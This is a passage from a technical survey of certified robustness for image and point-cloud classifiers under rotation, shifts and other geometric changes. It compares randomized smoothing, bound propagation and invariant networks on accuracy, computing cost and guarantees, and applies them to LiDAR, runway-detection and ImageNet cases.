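Interpolation also complicates combinations of geometric changes. Bounja and Sakat (2026) show in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* that a classifier's separate responses to rotation and shift may not determine its response to both. For example, the brightness of a pixel on a vertical white line, one pixel wide, falls from 1 to 0.9 if a shift moves its source point 0.1 pixels to the left or a small rotation moves it 0.1 pixels to the right. Adding the two losses predicts a brightness of 0.8, but the movements cancel when combined, so the pixel stays white.

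A formula for the joint effect incorrectly predicted whether the label changed for 10.23% of 16,384 transformed versions of 256 photographs. Adding the separate responses gave the wrong prediction for 11.97%, and measuring the response directly in the combined direction did so for 10.00%. A separate search on CIFAR-10 found 51 transformations that changed the label when it used the joint formula, compared with 41 when it used the separate responses.

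These are predictions for small changes, not certificates, but the same interaction affects certification. A certifier cannot combine separate certificates for rotation and shifts into one that covers both. It has to bound the pixel values over pieces that each cover a range of angles and shifts together, and then add the noise to those bounds.

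## Comparing the costs and choosing a method

None of the studies above ran smoothing, bound propagation and a G-CNN on the same network and the same images. Their closest shared setting is rotating CIFAR-10 images by up to 10°. In this setting, Li and colleagues tested TSS; Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested Super-DeepG; and Yang and colleagues tested FGV on a network with certified geometric training (CGT). The G-CNN in the last column is the one Dumont and colleagues attacked.

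| | TSS | Super-DeepG | FGV with CGT | G-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 110 layers | 5 layers | 5 layers | 44 layers |
| Test images | 500 | first 100 | all 10,000 | full test set |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 83.2 | 74 | 80.5 | 93.9 |
| Certified accuracy, ±10° (%) | 70.6 | 65 | 63.2 | none between quarter turns |
| Guarantee | 99.9% confidence | deterministic | deterministic | deterministic, if exactly invariant |
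| Certification time per image | 52.8 s | 1.9 s | 0.47 s | none |
| Network runs per prediction | hundreds to thousands | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why the figures do not rank the methods

The test sets differ in size. Super-DeepG's 65% comes from only 100 images, so its 95% confidence interval extends about nine points either way and includes both 70.6% and 63.2%. The first 100 images may also be easier than the rest. For small combined changes in scale, rotation, contrast and brightness, Yang and colleagues certified 49% of the 100 images used in earlier work but only 42.3% of the full test set.

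The networks differ even more, and the certified share depends on the network as much as on the verifier. Super-DeepG ranks first after dividing by clean accuracy, having certified 88% of the images that its network classified correctly, compared with 85% for TSS and 79% for FGV. On the network with CGT, Super-DeepG and FGV certified the same share, but on the network without it, FGV's share was 42 percentage points lower.

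Li and colleagues report 70.6% for their own method and 62.5% for DeepG, but they ran DeepG on different networks, the ones supplied with its code. The test images apparently differed too, since 62.5% of 500 images is not a whole number.

The threats also differ. At every angle, Li and colleagues black out the area outside the largest centred circle, which is about 21% of the image. In the other two tests, black corners appear only when the image is rotated. The published formula for Super-DeepG also places the centre of rotation half a pixel away from FGV's along each axis, which adds a shift of about 0.12 pixels at 10°.

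TSS's certificates are statistical, but this hardly affects its percentage, since 500 attempts produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average. It does matter to a user who must rely on the certificate for one particular image.

A fairer comparison would use the same images, padding, centre and architecture for every method but train separate weights for each, because smoothing needs a network that tolerates noise and FGV needs one with tight interval bounds.

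### The loss of clean accuracy

The accuracy lost to smoothing depends mainly on how much pixel noise it needs. The table compares the clean accuracy (%) of Li and colleagues' smoothed classifiers with that of ordinary networks of the same architecture.

| Data and threat | Ordinary, clean | TSS, clean | TSS, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 98.6 | 99.4 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 88.6 | 83.2 | 70.6 |
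| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 88.6 | 82.6 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-10, shift up to 20 pixels | 88.6 | 87.0 | 80.8 |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 74.4 | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, shift up to 100 pixels | 74.4 | 73.0 | 50.0 |
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 74.4 | 72.2 | 70.0 |

For shifts and brightness changes, TSS randomizes the transformation itself and adds no pixel noise, so clean accuracy drops by about two points or less. For rotation, it adds pixel noise with σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.5 on ImageNet. The noise is probably larger on ImageNet because the images are larger. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same average change per value gives an ℓ2 distance seven times as large, and covering a larger distance requires more noise.

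The effect of certified training on accuracy is harder to isolate, because Yang and colleagues mainly compare CGT with networks trained against pixel attacks, not with ordinarily trained networks. Relative to the networks trained against pixel attacks, CGT raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.3 points for rotations of ±10° and by 1.6 points for small rotations with shearing, but lowered it by 1.9 points for the combination of four changes. The 80.5% in the first table reflects the small network as well as the certified training, since a five-layer network would probably be less accurate than a 110-layer one under any training.

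Building quarter-turn symmetry into a classifier usually raises clean accuracy, but it does not certify robustness to the angles in between. The original CIFAR-10 design is not exactly invariant to quarter turns either.

### Computing time before and after deployment

At the speeds in the first table, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take FGV about 80 minutes, Super-DeepG just over five hours and TSS about six days. Those speeds come from tests on three different graphics processors. The same FGV test on the same network took 0.47 seconds per image on the newer processor that Yang and colleagues used and 1.04 seconds on the one that Cohen and colleagues used. The networks also differ in size. Based on their layer sizes, one run of the 110-layer network takes about 250 million multiplications, roughly 30 times as many as the five-layer network.

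TSS takes longer to certify against wider rotation ranges and combinations of changes. On CIFAR-10, widening the range from ±10° to ±30° increased its time from 52.8 to 141 seconds per image, and adding brightness changes and pixel noise increased it to 520 seconds. On ImageNet, rotation alone took 2,358 seconds per image, so the 500 test images would take one machine almost two weeks.

Certification happens once, before deployment, but prediction requires computation for every input. Verified and invariant networks each need only one run per input, though a G-CNN may do more arithmetic in that run. Smoothed classifiers need up to 10,000 runs per image according to Yang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, but many images need far fewer.

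A deployed TSS classifier adds noise to the received image and takes one vote, without checkpoints. The number of noisy copies it needs depends on the top class's share of the vote. For every rotated version of a certified image, that share is at least

Φ((R − M)/σ),

where R is the smallest certified radius at the checkpoints and M is the largest distance to the nearest checkpoint. In the earlier worked case, σ was 0.25 and R was 0.32. With four checkpoints, M was 0.309 and the share could be as low as 0.518. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 10,500 copies are then enough for a simple majority to pick the right class with 99.9% probability. A fifth checkpoint reduced M to 0.258, which raises the guaranteed share to 0.598 and cuts the requirement to about 360 copies.

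Extra checkpoints slow down certification but can show that a vote that needs much less computation is enough. Even so, 360 copies of each frame from a 30-frame-per-second camera would require 10,800 network runs per second.

### A decision procedure

Before choosing a certifier, it helps to rotate each test image through a grid of angles and measure the share of images that the network classifies correctly at every angle. No method can certify a larger share. If the share is too low, the network needs better training first. For randomized smoothing, the test should use the smoothed classifier's majority vote.

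The answers to five questions then narrow the choice.

1. Does the transformation act exactly on the data? Rotations of point clouds do, and so do quarter turns of square images. An invariant network then guarantees the whole orbit with no computation per input. If the threat consists of a manageable number of transformations, such as shifts by a few whole pixels, running the network on each of them settles the matter. Other image rotations need smoothing or bound propagation.
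2. Does the user need the whole orbit or a limited range? If orientation affects the label, as with a 6 and a 9, only a range makes sense. For the full circle on images, quarter-turn invariance reduces the range to be certified to −45° to 45°.
3. Can the attacker add noise? For point clouds, smoothing an invariant classifier covers noise at every angle. For images, TSS handles ℓ2 noise. Bound propagation suits ℓ∞ noise, but so far without published results for rotation with independent pixel noise.
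4. Must the guarantee be deterministic? If so, sampled votes are ruled out. They are also ruled out if the system has time for only one network run per answer.
5. Is the network large? Smoothing works with any network that can process enough noisy copies. Deterministic geometric certificates have reached Tiny ImageNet, at low certified accuracy. A user who needs a deterministic guarantee for a larger network has to shrink the network, narrow the range or give up the proof.

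### A LiDAR or molecular classifier

A LiDAR scanner measures distances with laser pulses and records the scene as a point cloud. Molecules are also represented as lists of atom positions. Both can be rotated exactly, so an invariant network is the natural choice.

The built-in symmetry should match the task. Cars and pedestrians stand upright, so a LiDAR classifier needs invariance only to rotations about the vertical axis. Full three-dimensional invariance would discard useful information about which way is up. A molecule has no preferred orientation, but its mirror image can have different effects in the body, so the network should be invariant to rotations but not to reflections. Frame averaging then uses four poses instead of eight.

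A user who also wants a guarantee against noise can smooth the invariant network and use the orbit-based certificate. The certified limit applies to the Euclidean norm of the error over the whole cloud. Smoothing with σ = 10 cm and a top-class share of 0.9 certifies a norm of only 13 cm, while an error of 1 cm at each of 1,024 points has a norm of 32 cm. The certificate can still cover errors larger than 1 cm if they affect only a few points.

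The rotation guarantee also applies only to the recorded points. When a real car turns, the scanner records other parts of its surface, so the new scan is not an exact rotation of the old one.

### An aircraft runway detector

A landing aircraft rolls and pitches within limits, so the detector needs a certificate for a range of camera movements. Cohen and colleagues, who target this application, require a deterministic guarantee, so only bound propagation is suitable. Super-DeepG covers roll and small changes in scale, such as those from a change in distance. On CIFAR-10, it certified 75 of 79 correctly classified images for scaling by up to 1%. The homography method of Durand and colleagues is the closest match for pitch, yaw and sideways movement.

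Both methods have so far certified only classifiers, whereas a runway detector outputs a position. Cohen and colleagues name object detection as their next step. A verifier can bound a numerical output, as with the steering network of Yang and colleagues, so bounding the coordinates of the runway's corners seems feasible. The detected position should move with the camera, so the test has to undo that movement before comparing the outputs.

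Durand and colleagues certified hardly any images on their own runway classifier, even for rotations of 1°. They had neither trained the network for certification nor cut the ranges into smaller pieces, so those are the obvious first steps.

Padding also matters, because a tilted camera does not produce the black corners that padding can add to a rotated image. If the network receives a central square cut from a larger frame, the verifier can take the missing pixels from that frame. For rotations of up to 10°, a frame 16% wider and taller than the crop is enough.

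It is less clear what regulators would accept. In aviation, certification means approval by an authority, whereas a robustness certificate is a proof about one image. Durand and colleagues argue that regulated industries need formal guarantees, demonstrated under a system's intended operating conditions. They cite two 2024 documents, the US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety assurance and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning. They say they followed current safety recommendations in choosing a low-criticality use, in which the network only informs the pilot's decision to land or go around.

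They do not claim that either agency requires a particular range of angles or a minimum certified accuracy, or that either bans statistical guarantees. The preference for deterministic proofs in this literature is therefore the researchers' own engineering judgement, not a legal requirement. An applicant would have to agree the acceptance criteria with the authority and derive the range of movements from the aircraft's operating limits.

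### A classifier for ImageNet-sized photographs

Of the methods compared here, only smoothing has produced worst-case rotation certificates on ImageNet. It substantially reduces accuracy and takes a lot of computing time, so using it for rotation alone is worthwhile only if someone needs the certificate.

Once brightness changes are added, the smoothed classifier's guaranteed accuracy is higher than the ordinary network's accuracy under attack. For rotations of ±30° with brightness changes of ±20%, Li and colleagues certified 26.8% of images, while the ordinary network classified 21.2% correctly under attack. For brightness changes alone, within ±40%, the figures are 70.0% and 18.4%.

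A photo service could therefore certify its classifier against brightness changes or shifts, which reduces clean accuracy only slightly, and rely on training and attack tests for rotation. It would still have to run the classifier on many randomly altered copies of each photo to collect the votes that smoothing needs. Smoothing is also not always the best defence against changes outside the certified set. On ImageNet photographs with strong fog, snow and other corruptions, a network trained with the data augmentation method AugMix reached 25.7% accuracy, compared with 21.9% for a TSS classifier and 18.3% for an ordinary network.

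### Signs of an overstated claim

- The robustness figure is an average over attacks, like the success rates of Dumont and colleagues, and not a worst case for each image.
- The paper gives an average certified angle instead of the share of images certified for a fixed range. Li and colleagues cite an average of 46.24° for Semantify-NN on MNIST. At most 92.48% of the images can then be certified to 50°, because a larger share would push the average above 46.24°. The true share could also be zero, if every image were certified to exactly 46.24°.
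- A network is called rotation-invariant without a list of the angles for which this holds exactly.
- A smoothing certificate for images converts vote shares directly into degrees, as if two rotations combined exactly into one, without a proven bound on the effect of interpolation.
- The certificate holds only against randomly chosen angles. The 16% that Fischer and colleagues report for ImageNet is therefore not comparable with the 30.4% of TSS.
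- The percentage leaves out images that the network misclassified, which turns DeepG's 65% on CIFAR-10 into 88%.
- The deployed system runs the base network once, although the certificate is for the smoothed vote.
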